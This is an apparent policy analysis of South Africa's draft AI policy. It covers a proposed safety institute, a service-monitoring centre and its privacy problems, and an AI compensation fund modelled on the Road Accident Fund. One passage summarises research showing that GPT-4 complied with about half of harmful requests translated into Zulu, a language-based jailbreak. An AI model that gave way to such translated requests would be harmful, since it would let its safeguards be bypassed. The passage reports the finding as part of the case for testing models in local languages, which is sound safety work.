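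The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies did not say whether the institute would test AI models, the work for which its largest counterpart abroad is best known.

### What such institutes do

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in November 2023, tests leading models before developers release them, tells the British and allied governments about new risks, and has more than £15 million in grants for research into solutions. To test a model's hacking skills, for example, evaluators can give it a practice network with known weaknesses and record how far it gets.

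Institutes also publish their methods, because small choices can greatly change a result. Suppose a model breaks into the practice network in 30% of attempts. If the evaluators let it try ten times, and each attempt is independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Two institutes could therefore correctly report either that the model usually fails or that it almost always succeeds, depending on how many attempts they allow.

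Governments that want to compare results therefore need common rules. The US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the standards institute NIST and has drafted best practices for automated benchmark tests (NIST, 2026). AISI has released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and several other national institutes already use it, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). A South African institute could have started with the same software at no cost.

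### Britain and Kenya

Britain's AISI is large. The science department, DSIT (2026), said in its annual report that the institute had more than 100 technical staff, had tested over 30 models and had access agreements with the major developers. The institute's budget was £66 million in 2025/26, and DSIT planned £60 million for each of the next four years. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). At about R22 to the pound, £60 million is R1.3 billion, more than nine times the probable budget of South Africa's Information Regulator.

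Even so, AISI depends on goodwill for its access to unreleased models, because it has no legal power to make a company share one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days.

Kenya, by contrast, takes part in the same international work but has not published staff or budget figures for a comparable institute or announced any agreements to test models before release. Foreign grants and multinational companies fund most AI research in the country, according to the International Science Council (2026). A Kenyan institute funded the same way could end up testing its donors' products.

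Kenya's strengths are in diplomacy and training. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, represents it abroad. In December 2025 it led the adoption of a UN resolution on AI and the environment, which The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* describes as the first of its kind. A centre at JKUAT, a university near Nairobi, trains people in AI and became a founding member of a UN-supported training network in July 2026.

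A South African institute's access to AI models would have been closer to Kenya's than to Britain's, because South Africa is a small market for AI developers and its relations with Washington have been strained since 2025. If the White House could interrupt Britain's access, a South African institute should not have depended on seeing models early.

The National AI Safety Institute could still have done useful work on models that anyone can download. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that tested only downloadable models would therefore have been months rather than years behind the frontier. It could also have bought ordinary access to closed models after their release, when South Africans start using them.

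### The international network

South Africa does not belong to the international network of AI safety institutes. The AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African country on the list. It was also the only African member at the network's first meeting in November 2024, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*.

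The group began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government. Together, the members mostly compare testing methods and try to agree on good practice, which fits the new name. They met in San Diego in 2025 and in Seoul in 2026, both times alongside a large machine-learning conference.

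The DCDT wanted its institute to work with "similar international bodies", but the draft does not mention the international network of AI safety institutes. Kenya's membership suggests that a country does not need a laboratory as large as Britain's to join. Members also use the network to promote their national interests, as NIST says the United States does, so a country outside it has less say over what members measure.

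Language testing is the clearest example of what South Africa could have contributed. In 2023 three researchers at Brown University, Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach, translated harmful requests into Zulu and put them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It complied with about half of them, compared with about 1% in English. GPT-4 is long out of date, but someone has to repeat the test on each new model and in South Africa's other official languages. Network members have tested models in Kiswahili, one of Kenya's official languages, but few people outside southern Africa could do the same in isiXhosa or Sesotho.

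### Who could have staffed it

The draft names several groups that could have supplied researchers, although it does not connect any of them to the Safety Institute:

- **The CSIR**, the state research council, which section 4.5 asks for applied research and technical expertise on AI.
- **The Artificial Intelligence Institute of South Africa**, whose mandate the DCDT wanted to review (section 9.1.1.1).
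- **University hubs** in Johannesburg, Tshwane and the Free State, and a military one at Stellenbosch (section 9.5.2).
- **The Centre for AI Research**, a network of university groups that commented on the 2024 framework.

The University of Cape Town, which the DCDT left out of its list of hubs, has had an AI safety research hub since 2025.

Most of these groups build AI applications or study the underlying methods, and only some of their researchers would know how to test a model for dangerous abilities. The others could learn, particularly with free software and help from other institutes. Keeping researchers would be harder, since developers abroad pay far more. AISI has recruited well despite paying less than private companies, but a London institute with access to unreleased models can offer an ambitious researcher more than a new one in Pretoria could.

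The DCDT did not give the institute a legal form. The UK's AISI is a directorate of a government department, with no board or statute of its own. South Africa could similarly have started with a small team at the CSIR, which already employs researchers and can sign agreements with universities. The team could have tested models, published its results and advised existing regulators without an Act of Parliament or a new public entity. If its work had proved useful, the government could have expanded it.

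### A centre that watches services

The Integrated AI-Powered Monitoring Centre described in section 4.6 would have monitored service delivery rather than AI. It would "monitor as a central nerve-centre" to make "all service delivery (and related) touchpoints in each sector of government and society" more efficient. A touchpoint is any moment when a person deals with a service, such as a clinic visit, a licence renewal or a call about a burst pipe.

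The DCDT called both the monitoring centre and the National AI Commission a "nerve-centre", but the monitoring centre would have had a much broader scope, covering everything the government does for people.

It might have been larger still, because the text includes the words "and society". That phrase could cover only private organisations that provide public services, such as a charity that runs a clinic for the health department, or it could also cover banks, shops, private schools and churches. The DCDT probably did not intend to extend efficiency measurement to churches, but the draft sets no limit.

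### The case for monitoring services

Many South Africans depend on public services that work badly, and the government often learns of failures late. Suppose several clinics in a district run out of insulin every winter. A system that compared deliveries, stock and past demand could warn the district weeks ahead, and managers could move supplies from clinics with plenty. It could also spot a licensing office where queues had doubled, or an area where water pressure kept falling at night, which is often a sign of a leak.

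Section 9.6.3 supports this kind of use, proposing predictive analytics, planning tools and chatbots for the government, with pilot projects before wider adoption. It also ties public-sector AI to Batho Pele ("people first"), principles the government adopted in 1997 for how public servants should treat the public.

A warning only helps if someone acts on it. A better forecast will not prevent an insulin shortage if the province has not paid the supplier. The draft also mentions only efficiency, which is a risky target. A nurse who sees 50 patients a day looks more efficient than one who sees 35, even if many of the first nurse's patients have to come back because she was too rushed to treat them properly. The centre would have needed to measure quality as well as speed.

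South Africa's Presidency already has a Department of Planning, Monitoring and Evaluation, which tracks government performance and has sent teams to inspect clinics, schools and police stations. The DCDT did not mention this department in section 4.5 or explain why it could not run the new system. The department would be the natural choice to run a pilot, for example on medicine stocks in one province.

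### Combining the data

Section 8 of the draft proposes a related "AI cross-system intelligence integration mechanism". It would combine data from different sources to give "a complete security and activity view" (section 8.1). It would also consolidate data from various sectors and improve decisions in real time (section 8.2).

Section 8 covers how the government would check whether its AI policy was working. Officials would need figures such as how many hospitals use AI or how many systems have passed a bias test. They would not need these figures in real time, and the figures have little to do with security.

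The DCDT did not specify whose activity the mechanism would show, who would run it or who could see the results. A view of security and activity could simply mean the combined logs of many computer systems, which cybersecurity teams often use to spot an intruder moving between them. The wording would also cover a system that combined people's health, tax, welfare and police records.

The draft never links the mechanism to the monitoring centre, but the two would fit together easily because the centre would need data from every sector and the mechanism would collect it. Section 9.6.3.1 calls for "integrated, data-powered infrastructure" alongside the monitoring centres, and there would be little reason to build that twice. If the government combined the mechanism and the centre, a system for finding long queues would share its data with a system for security.

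### What privacy law would allow

The privacy risk depends mostly on how detailed the data are. A clinic can report that it saw 212 patients on Tuesday and that they waited three hours on average without revealing anything about any individual patient. But if it sends each patient's identity number, the centre can match the visit to other records. If someone collects medicine every month from a clinic that mainly treats HIV, everyone with access to the system can then infer a probable diagnosis.

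Section 14 of the Constitution gives everyone a right to privacy, and section 1.3 of the draft lists it among the rights that AI must not violate. Under section 36 of the Constitution, the state can limit a right only through a law of general application, and the limit must be reasonable and justifiable, which depends partly on whether the state could achieve its purpose in a less intrusive way. A policy is not a law of general application, so the government could not have relied on the draft alone to justify a system that invaded people's privacy.

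The Constitutional Court applied similar reasoning to surveillance in 2021, in a case brought by the amaBhungane Centre for Investigative Journalism. It declared a state agency's bulk interception of communications unlawful because no statute authorised it. The case shows that the court expects clear legislation before the state collects information about people on a large scale, although combining departments' records is different from intercepting communications.

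Under POPIA, a department that collected information for one purpose may normally reuse it only for a compatible one. Research and statistics are generally acceptable if nobody publishes the results in a form that identifies people, so the centre could probably have studied waiting times. Passing a patient's records to a security system would be much harder to defend. An organisation also needs the Information Regulator's authorisation before it uses identity numbers for a new purpose in order to link its records with those of other organisations, and the mechanism might have done something very similar.

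POPIA exempts some processing of personal information by public bodies for national security and crime prevention, but only to the extent that other legislation contains adequate safeguards. Calling the mechanism a security system would not by itself have exempted it from POPIA, but the label could have led to long disputes about which parts were exempt.

The draft is inconsistent on privacy. The DCDT called for strict enforcement of POPIA, privacy impact assessments and data minimisation (collecting no more than a task requires) in section 9.3.2.1. Minimisation is hard to reconcile with a "complete" view of activity. It is even harder to reconcile with section 9.2.2.1, which states that local personal data "must be treated as a public good" because they provide market intelligence and other advantages.

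A safer design would give the centre most of what it needed. Each department could keep its own records, calculate its own waiting times and shortages, and send the centre only the totals. Departments would have to leave out very small numbers, since a report of one patient with a rare disease in a village might identify that person. Security staff could monitor computer logs separately. Tracking one person across several services, which is sometimes useful, would be harder, but Parliament could authorise it for particular purposes with proper safeguards.

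### Is it an oversight body?

The monitoring centre appears in many lists of AI oversight bodies. Deneys' *South Africa’s draft artificial intelligence policy* includes it among seven bodies "to oversee AI governance". The DCDT's draft supports this reading, because section 4.6 introduces all seven as entities "for regulation of AI in South Africa". But Bowmans named only the other six, and Webber Wentzel's list ends with the Safety Institute.

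The monitoring centre was a proposed institution but not an oversight body. The Safety Institute comes closer to being one because its research would have helped regulators, though it could not have issued orders. The monitoring centre would itself have needed oversight. Section 9.6.1 requires a human rights impact assessment for every public-sector AI system, and the Regulatory Authority would have had good reason to audit the centre early.

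## The AI Insurance Superfund and the gap in liability law

The AI Insurance Superfund would have compensated people for harm from AI when it was hard to tell who was liable. South African law does leave some of these people without a claim, but the DCDT's draft described the fund too briefly for anyone to work out who would qualify or how much they would get.

### The text of the proposal

In section 4.6(e), the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies proposed a fund modelled on the Road Accident Fund (RAF) to "compensate individuals or entities harmed by AI-driven outcomes". The fund would be "a safety net in cases where liability is difficult to determine", especially for systems in "ambiguous decision-making spaces". Section 9.3.1.1 repeats this passage almost word for word.

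Two other passages describe the fund differently. Section 7.3(e) mentions only "affected individuals", which would exclude companies. Section 9.3.1 calls the fund a possible "guarantee of compensation" for damage from "AI-based decisions". A guarantee suggests that the fund would always pay, whereas a safety net might pay only after everything else had failed. "Decisions" is also narrower than "outcomes", since few people would call it a decision if a factory robot crushed a worker's hand.

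The DCDT did not explain what an ambiguous decision-making space is. It may have meant a situation in which a person and an AI system make a decision together, such as when a doctor uses software to help read a scan.

The draft leaves these questions open:

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Who pays in? | AI companies, the organisations that use their systems, or taxpayers could bear the cost |
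| Which harms count? | The fund could cover only injuries, or also lost money, discrimination and damaged reputations |
| What must a claimant prove? | She might have to show that AI probably caused the harm, or only that it might have |
| Is there a cap? | A low cap could leave a badly injured person without enough money for lifelong care |
| Could she still sue? | If the fund replaced her right to sue, it could leave her worse off |

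Section 4.4 lists what the policy would fund, including data centres, start-ups and research grants, but not the Superfund. The draft mentions no premiums or policyholders, although the Superfund's name suggests insurance.

The comparison with the RAF doesn't settle these questions, because the DCDT never said which features it wanted to copy. For instance, the RAF pays only if a driver was at fault, a rule that could hardly apply to a fund for cases in which nobody can establish fault.

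The phrase "difficult to determine" is also too narrow. Read literally, it covers victims who were probably harmed by someone's carelessness but cannot prove whose. It often excludes victims harmed by a system's mistake when everyone took reasonable care, because it is then clear that nobody is liable. Those victims may need the fund more. The DCDT probably wanted to help both groups, and should have written that the fund would pay when a victim had no realistic claim against anyone.

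Someone would also have to decide whether liability was difficult enough to determine for a victim to qualify. If victims had to sue and lose first, they would spend years in court before they could apply to the fund.

### A missed tumour

Suppose a patient, Thandi, has a chest X-ray at a private radiology practice. The practice uses an AI tool that a foreign company developed and a South African distributor sold. The tool marks the X-ray as clear, and the radiologist agrees after a quick look. Eight months later, another doctor finds lung cancer and sees a small tumour on the original X-ray.

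Thandi could sue in delict, the South African law of civil wrongs. She would have to prove five things on a balance of probabilities, which means that each is more likely than not:

- she suffered harm, such as pain, medical costs or lost earnings;
- a person or company did something, or failed to do something;
- that conduct was wrongful, which usually means that it breached a legal duty to her;
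- whoever was responsible acted intentionally or negligently;
- the conduct caused the harm.

She should have little trouble with the first three. She needed more aggressive treatment and lost income while she was ill. The radiologist read her X-ray and clearly owed her a duty of care. The developer probably owed her one too, since it sold a tool for diagnosing patients. She cannot sue the tool because an AI system is not a legal person.

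Negligence is harder to prove. Under the test that the Appellate Division set out in *Kruger v Coetzee* (1966), a person is negligent if a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen the harm and taken steps to prevent it, but they did not. Thandi doesn't have to show that anyone foresaw this particular mistake. Every developer of diagnostic software knows that it will miss some tumours, so the general kind of harm is foreseeable. It is harder to establish what steps a reasonable developer would have taken.

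Suppose the tool misses 5 tumours in every 100 and an average radiologist misses 10. The developer can argue that it built a good product and that Thandi was unlucky. A missed tumour is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, unlike a surgical swab left in a patient's abdomen. In *Goliath v MEC for Health, Eastern Cape* (2014), the Supreme Court of Appeal inferred negligence from such a swab when the health department offered no explanation for it.

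The radiologist has a weaker defence, although South African courts do not appear to have decided a damages claim for harm caused by AI. In the nearest cases, *Mavundla* and *Northbound Processing*, both from 2025, the High Court held lawyers responsible for citing judgments that did not exist, apparently after using AI tools. According to an article in FAnews, an insurance trade publication, *Mavundla* means that professionals have a duty to check their work whatever tools they use.

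That rule is easy to apply to a lawyer, who can look up a judgment in a few minutes. It is harder to apply to a radiologist, who may be using the tool because it detects things he might miss. The court would ask whether a reasonable radiologist would have spotted the tumour, and whether he would have relied on the tool as heavily as this one did. Thandi should win if the tumour was obvious, but she will probably lose if it was so faint that most radiologists would have missed it.

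### Several parties and an opaque model

Thandi could sue the radiologist, his practice, the distributor and the developer, but each can blame the others. The developer might argue that the practice used the wrong settings, and the practice might argue that the distributor never explained them.

If several people negligently caused the same harm, South African law lets the victim recover the full amount from any one of them, who can then claim contributions from the rest. So even with many possible defendants, Thandi needs to prove only that at least one was negligent and helped to cause her harm. Section 7.1 of the draft would have made it easier to find a defendant by requiring every institution that uses AI to name an accountable official or entity. But an official who took every reasonable precaution would still not be liable to her in delict.

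The model itself is harder to examine. It may contain millions of numerical settings, and a doctor could not read any of them as a reason for clearing the X-ray. Khanyile (2026) reports in *Draft AI Policy* that Donrich Thaldar and Siddharthiya Pillay, legal scholars at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, rely on earlier work by Bottomley and Thaldar to argue that such "black-box" systems make causation and fault "virtually impossible" to establish.

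This is too pessimistic. An expert can run Thandi's X-ray through the same version of the tool to see whether it misses the tumour again, then test the tool on several hundred similar images. Suppose Thandi has lung scars from tuberculosis, which is common in South Africa, and the developer trained the tool mainly on European patients without such scars. If the tool misses far more tumours in scarred lungs, and the developer never checked for this or warned doctors, Thandi has good evidence of negligence without anyone explaining the model's reasoning.

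The tests would be expensive, however, and the expert would need the right version of the tool, which the developer may have replaced by the time Thandi sues. Requiring companies to keep old versions and records of their results would help victims a great deal and cost much less than a compensation fund.

Thandi's claim can fail on causation even if the tool was badly made. She must show that the radiologist would probably have noticed the tumour if the tool had not marked the X-ray as clear, and that an earlier diagnosis would have made a difference.

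Suppose that 40 in 100 patients like her recover if doctors find the tumour on the first X-ray, but only 10 in 100 do if they find it eight months later, so the delay prevents 30 recoveries. If Thandi is among the 90 who do not recover after a late diagnosis, the chance that an earlier one would have saved her is 30 in 90, or a third. The usual test requires this to be "more likely than not", so she would probably get nothing for losing her chance of recovery, though she could still claim for any extra treatment the delay made necessary.

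The Constitutional Court has sometimes been more flexible. In *Lee v Minister of Correctional Services* (2012), a man caught tuberculosis in an overcrowded prison and could not prove which prisoner had infected him, or that proper precautions would have prevented it. The court found for him because they would have reduced the risk. Thandi could rely on *Lee*, but in 2015 the court held that judges need not use this approach where the ordinary test works.

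Thandi would face the same problem if a radiologist had missed the tumour without using any software. A fund that paid only for harm that AI had probably caused would also reject her claim, so its standard of proof matters a great deal.

If the foreign developer has no office or property in South Africa, Thandi may struggle to bring it before a South African court, and she would have to ask a foreign court to enforce any judgment. In section 9.6.2.1, the DCDT wanted foreign AI providers to meet "local accountability standards". These standards would have helped her only if they required providers to appoint a local representative whom victims could sue, or to carry insurance that paid out in South Africa.

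An injured patient would be worse off at a rural clinic with no radiologist. Thaldar and Pillay criticise the draft's demand for human oversight because AI fills gaps in clinics like this. They would rely on certification before use instead. They are probably right that an imperfect tool is better for patients than no diagnosis at all. But with no radiologist to sue, an injured patient would lose her easiest defendant, which strengthens the case for some kind of fund.

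### Product liability without negligence

Thandi might not have to prove negligence if she sues under the Consumer Protection Act of 2008. Before the Act, a victim of a defective product had to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. In *Wagener v Pharmacare* (2003), a woman whose arm was paralysed after an operation claimed that the local anaesthetic was defective. The Supreme Court of Appeal refused to create liability without fault and left that decision to Parliament.

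Parliament then passed section 61 of the Consumer Protection Act, which makes producers, importers, distributors and retailers liable for harm from unsafe or defective goods, or from inadequate instructions or warnings, even if they were not negligent. The Act's definition of goods includes software, data and code. Thandi could therefore sue the local distributor rather than sue abroad. If she showed that the developer had failed to warn doctors about scarred lungs, she might not need to prove anything about how it had trained the model.

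Section 61 of the Consumer Protection Act has several limits. A tool that misses 5% of tumours is not obviously defective, because the test is what people are generally entitled to expect, and nobody expects a diagnostic tool to be perfect. The distributor also has a defence if it could not reasonably have discovered the defect. That defence is easier to establish when the model is opaque, since a distributor that only resells software can hardly inspect the model. If the practice sends X-rays to a server abroad, a court would have to decide whether the developer supplied goods or a service, and whether anyone imported them.

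Bottomley and Thaldar also see a difficulty with systems that keep learning, because product law assumes that a product stays the same. A supplier can defend itself by showing that the defect did not exist when it supplied the goods. This defence could matter for a system that changes with every patient, but many medical tools stay fixed between updates, and a court could reasonably treat each update as a new supply.

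The Act also excludes many victims. In *Eskom Holdings v Halstead-Cleak* (2016), a cyclist was seriously burned by a low-hanging power line. The Supreme Court of Appeal held that he could not use section 61 because he was not Eskom's consumer in relation to that electricity. Thandi is in a better position, since the Act treats users of goods and beneficiaries of services as consumers even if they did not sign the contract. A bystander would probably have no claim under the section.

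Section 61 covers death, injury, illness and property damage, and financial losses that result from these. It does not cover damage to reputation or purely financial losses, such as the extra interest someone pays because of a faulty credit score.

### Claims under POPIA

Section 99 of POPIA fills part of that gap. People can sue an organisation that breached the Act's main duties, including section 71's rules on automated decisions, without proving intent or negligence. Courts can award money for distress as well as financial loss.

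This suits someone like Naledi, whose bank refused her a loan because of a false entry in her records. If the bank gave her no chance to respond to the automated refusal, she could claim for the breach. She would still have to prove her loss, which might be very small if another bank lent her the money at a similar rate.

Thandi could try the same route. Her X-ray and the false "clear" result are information about her health, which the practice must take reasonable steps to keep accurate. But she would have to show that the practice did too little to check the result, which is close to proving negligence.

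Her claim would also normally be against the practice, not the developer. Section 99 applies to the organisation that decides why and how to process the information, and a software company that only follows the practice's instructions usually doesn't decide this. Other defences include the victim's consent or fault, events that nobody could have controlled, and proof that compliance was not reasonably practicable.

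The three routes protect different people:

| Person harmed | Delict | Consumer Protection Act, section 61 | POPIA, section 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient whose tumour a tool misses | If someone was negligent | If the tool was defective | If the practice broke POPIA |
| Borrower with a faulty credit score | Difficult, because the loss is purely financial | No | If the bank broke POPIA |
| Neighbour whose house burns after an AI system overheats a battery next door | If someone was negligent | Probably not, because she is not a consumer | No |
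| Company that loses money on a faulty AI forecast | Difficult, and its contract may limit the claim | No | Rarely |

The clearest gap is for people who are seriously injured when nobody was negligent and the product was not legally defective. Bystanders who cannot use section 61 also have a good case for help. The company with the bad forecast has a much weaker one, because it chose to rely on the software and could have negotiated a better contract. Yet section 4.6 would let "entities" claim as well as individuals, without limiting the kind of loss.

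The DCDT could have found much of this by reviewing existing law. In section 9.3.2.1 of the draft, it proposed connecting the AI policy to the Consumer Protection Act, but only in a passage about data protection. The draft does not mention section 61 or section 99.

### Where the idea came from

The draft doesn't say who proposed the Superfund. The South African Insurance Association, which represents non-life insurers, made a submission on the 2024 framework, but the DCDT did not connect it to the fund. Thaldar and Pillay listed the Superfund among the things the draft "gets right" for healthcare and asked the DCDT to acknowledge academics' proposals where the draft matched them. This hints that the idea came from academics but doesn't establish it.

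The European Parliament had already suggested the general idea in 2017, with compulsory insurance for robots and a fund to cover damage that no insurance would pay for. The Citizen's *SA Draft AI Policy unveils superfund and sweeping oversight framework* (2026) was wrong to call an AI insurance fund "unheard of", though an actual national fund would have been unusual.

### How the press and lawyers described it

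The Citizen also called the Superfund "state-backed" and the "centrepiece" of the policy. The draft supports neither description. The DCDT promised no state money for the fund and no state guarantee of its debts. It also left the Superfund out of the policy objectives in section 4.2.

The Citizen described the fund as a safety net for "victims of algorithmic bias and AI errors". That may be what the DCDT had in mind, but section 4.6(e) does not mention bias, and the fund would apply mainly where liability is unclear. Someone refused a loan by a bank's biased model knows which bank refused her. The newspaper gave an unfair loan refusal as an example just after a sentence about the Ombudsperson and the Ethics Board, and the example fits the Ombudsperson much better than the fund.

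TechCentral, which called the Superfund perhaps the most unusual of the new bodies, kept the condition about liability in its description, as did the law firm Webber Wentzel. Werksmans, another law firm, described a fund for "people harmed by AI-driven decisions", which leaves out both the condition and the companies that could have claimed. A client who read only that summary might have expected the fund to pay for every harmful decision, even when a company was plainly liable.

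Werksmans thought the draft's plans for new institutions were perhaps too ambitious. Its lawyer Ahmore Burger-Smidt told Daily Investor that the new bodies, including the Superfund, could fragment an already complex regulatory system. This objection is stronger against the overlapping regulators than against the Superfund, because no existing body pays compensation for AI harm in general.

Insurers would have had a stake in the fund, which could have competed with the liability cover they sell or paid for harm they refused to insure. The South African Insurance Association's *Response to Consultation* argues that financial institutions govern their own AI best within their existing risk management, not in standalone structures. This argument is about companies' internal governance, so it is not evidence that insurers opposed the Superfund.

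### For and against the fund

Thaldar and Pillay supported the Superfund but thought it would be "a blunt instrument" on its own. They wanted a special institution to run it, settle disputes through reconciliation instead of litigation, and develop guidelines from what it learned. In Thandi's case, the radiologist and the developer could explain what had happened, the fund could pay her, and the institution could warn other hospitals about scarred lungs.

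This is a good idea for medical errors, because patients often want an explanation and an assurance that the mistake won't happen again. It would work only if doctors and developers spoke openly, which they may not do if Thandi can use their statements in court. Parliament would have to protect those statements without letting companies hide evidence of serious negligence. The new institution's work would also overlap with that of the Ombudsperson and the Safety Institute, so the DCDT would have done better to assign it to one of them.

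The most detailed opposition came from the Association for Competitive Technology (ACT), a global trade association for small software developers. In comments on 10 June, ACT (2026) urged the department not to create the fund. It argued that levies would burden start-ups before they earned any revenue, and that a shared, no-fault fund would give developers less reason to prevent harm. It also pointed to the RAF's financial troubles. *Let's not waste this Road Accident Fund crisis* (Grootes, 2026) reports that by October the RAF was struggling with unpaid claims and shrinking income from the fuel levy.

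ACT assumed the levies and the no-fault rule, neither of which is in the draft. Both assumptions are reasonable, since the RAF runs on a levy and a fund for unclear liability would be of little use if claimants had to prove fault. But ACT was criticising one possible version of the Superfund, and its members would have helped pay for it.

ACT also proposed that the government first study how existing law deals with harm from AI, then fill any gaps with the narrowest measure that would work. This is sensible advice even for someone who favours a fund. Parliament could, for example, extend section 61 of the Consumer Protection Act to bystanders and make clear that it covers software running on a foreign server. These amendments would help many injured people without a new institution. They would not help Thandi if the tool was as good as anyone could expect and the radiologist took reasonable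 care, so the case for a fund rests mainly on patients like her.

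## How the Road Accident Fund works and what has gone wrong with it

The DCDT modelled the Superfund on the Road Accident Fund (RAF), from which victims of road accidents claim instead of suing the driver. Because the RAF pays only if a driver was at fault, it has to investigate each crash and value each victim's losses. It has done both badly for years, and by mid-2026 its unpaid claims equalled about five months of its income.

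South Africa introduced compulsory private insurance for road injuries in the 1940s and switched to a fuel levy in the 1980s. The current fund operates under the *Road Accident Fund Act, 1996* (1996), which took effect in May 1997. The *Road Accident Fund Amendment Act, 2005* (2006) reduced what victims could claim, and the main cuts took effect in August 2008.

### Who can claim, and for what

The deputy transport minister, Mkhuleko Hlengwa, put the levy at about R2.27 a litre in August 2026, according to *RAF moves to curb default judgments as legal reforms gather pace*, an article on the financial services news site Moonstone. A driver who buys 50 litres pays the fund about R113. Careful and reckless drivers pay the same rate, and owners of electric cars pay nothing.

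Under section 17 of the Act, a victim must prove that her injury arose from the driving of a motor vehicle and that the driver or owner was negligent or otherwise acted wrongfully. Drivers who cause their own accidents get nothing. If both sides were careless, the fund reduces the payment by the victim's share of the blame. Passengers are rarely to blame, so they usually need to show only that some driver was slightly negligent. The fund also pays victims of hit-and-run drivers, under stricter rules.

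In return, section 21 abolishes the victim's right to sue the driver, the vehicle's owner or the driver's employer for the injury. The victim can still sue if the fund is unable to pay, and this exception could become important if the fund's finances get much worse.

Victims can claim medical costs and lost income. If someone dies, the family can claim funeral costs and lost financial support. General damages, meaning money for pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life, are available only for serious injuries. A doctor has to find that the victim has lost at least 30% of overall physical or mental function or has suffered another grave consequence, such as permanent serious disfigurement.

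The Act also caps compensation for lost income. The cap was R160,000 a year in 2008, and quarterly adjustments for inflation have more than doubled it since. A surgeon who can no longer operate may recover only a fraction of her income, and she cannot sue the driver for the rest.

The fund can try to recover what it paid from whoever caused the accident, but never more than the victim could have won by suing. Section 25 mostly limits this right of recourse to serious misconduct, such as driving drunk or without a licence, so a driver who was merely careless pays nothing beyond the levy.

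Lawyers' and victims' groups challenged the 2008 changes in the Constitutional Court and mostly lost. In *Law Society of South Africa v Minister for Transport* (2010), the court upheld the income cap and the end of claims against drivers. But it struck down a tariff for medical treatment because the rates were too low to buy adequate care for people with paralysis.

### One claim in numbers

Suppose Sipho, a courier who earns R240,000 a year, is riding his motorcycle when a car turns across his path. He breaks his leg badly and misses a year of work. The driver should have given way, but Sipho was speeding, so the fund assigns him 20% of the blame. His income is below the cap.

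| Loss | Full amount | What the fund owes (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital bills | R100,000 | R80,000 |
| One year's income | R240,000 | R192,000 |
| General damages | R500,000 | R400,000 |
| **Total** | **R840,000** | **R672,000** |

If the doctor decides the injury is not serious, Sipho loses the general damages and gets R272,000. If he will need another operation in five years, the fund can give him a written undertaking to pay 80% of the cost when it arises.

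Most claimants use a lawyer, whose fee often depends on winning. South African law caps this fee at a quarter of the award, which would be R168,000 here, although the fund also pays part of a successful claimant's legal costs.

### From the form to the payment

A claim goes through these steps:

1. The victim lodges a form called the RAF 1, with a medical report, within three years of the accident. She has only two years if nobody can identify the driver or owner.
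2. The fund has 60 days to object to the form. If it misses this deadline, the law treats the claim as valid.
3. The victim cannot sue the fund for 120 days after lodging the claim. The fund is supposed to use this time to investigate and make an offer.
4. If they do not agree, she can issue a summons, generally within five years of the accident.
5. The fund pays after a settlement or a court judgment.

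In one case, a claimant left the medical part of the form blank but attached hospital records. The Supreme Court of Appeal (2020) accepted the records as enough and added that the fund had failed to object within the 60 days allowed.

Payment can take a long time after a claim is settled. The fund used to have a 180-day moratorium on paying settled claims, but the High Court refused to extend it in September 2025. According to Moonstone's *RAF drops audit fight as investigation into R1bn media contracts heats up*, about R20 billion in claims then became payable, while the fund had only R4 billion to R5 billion in cash.

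### Where the money goes

The National Treasury recorded R46.5 billion in levy income for 2025/26, or 99.4% of the fund's income. The approved budget had assumed R55 billion. The fund spent R47.9 billion, including R43.3 billion on transfers, mostly claims, and R2.7 billion on staff. That left a deficit of R1.2 billion.

This deficit is a poor measure of the fund's finances because the fund can delay payments when it runs short of cash, which keeps its spending close to its income however quickly new claims arrive. Clearing the current payment queue alone would take about five months of income.

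*As little as 6% of RAF spend goes to medical care* (Child, 2026) puts compensation for lost income at 53% of the Fund's spending. This helps people who can no longer work, but two people with the same injury can receive very different amounts because one had a better-paid job. The cap only partly reduces this inequality.

The fund paid out R4.6 billion in April 2026 and R6.2 billion in May, compared with R1.6 billion in April 2025. It reported R8.9 billion for the quarter, which is less than April and May combined, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. A parliamentary statement in allAfrica's *Liquidity Challenges Facing the Road Accident Fund Concern the Portfolio Committee* (2026) gives monthly payments of R25 billion. That cannot be right either, because it is more than half of what the fund spends in a year.

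### How much does the fund owe?

Published figures run from about R20 billion to more than R500 billion, partly because they measure different things:

- Selane (2026), in *Unpaid RAF claims climb to R21bn, here's why*, reported the claims waiting for payment in July 2026.
- Daily Investor's *State-owned fund that owes South Africans R40 billion is technically insolvent* used the fund's own accounts for 2024/25. Total liabilities were almost three times its assets.
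- The Parliament of South Africa (2026) cited estimated liabilities of nearly R100 billion in February.
- The motoring site TopAuto reported debts of more than R500 billion.

The number of open claims is easier to interpret. The news agency GroundUp put it at over 440,000 at the end of March 2025. Most of these claimants were still waiting for a decision rather than payment, and some will get nothing.

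The biggest dispute about the fund's debts was over accounting. Until 2021 the fund accounted for claims much as an insurer would. It then switched to an international standard for social benefits, IPSAS 42, and its reported liabilities fell from about R327 billion to R34 billion.

Suppose 1,000 people are injured in March and their claims will eventually cost R300,000 each. An insurer would record an estimated liability of R300 million at once, even if nobody had lodged a claim by the end of the financial year on 31 March. The fund's use of IPSAS 42 would keep most of that sum out of its accounts until the claims were much further along.

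The smaller figure is useful for deciding how much cash the fund needs soon, but judging whether the levy is high enough requires the larger one, which equalled about seven years of levy income. Treasury officials and accounting experts told Parliament that the new method recognised liabilities too late.

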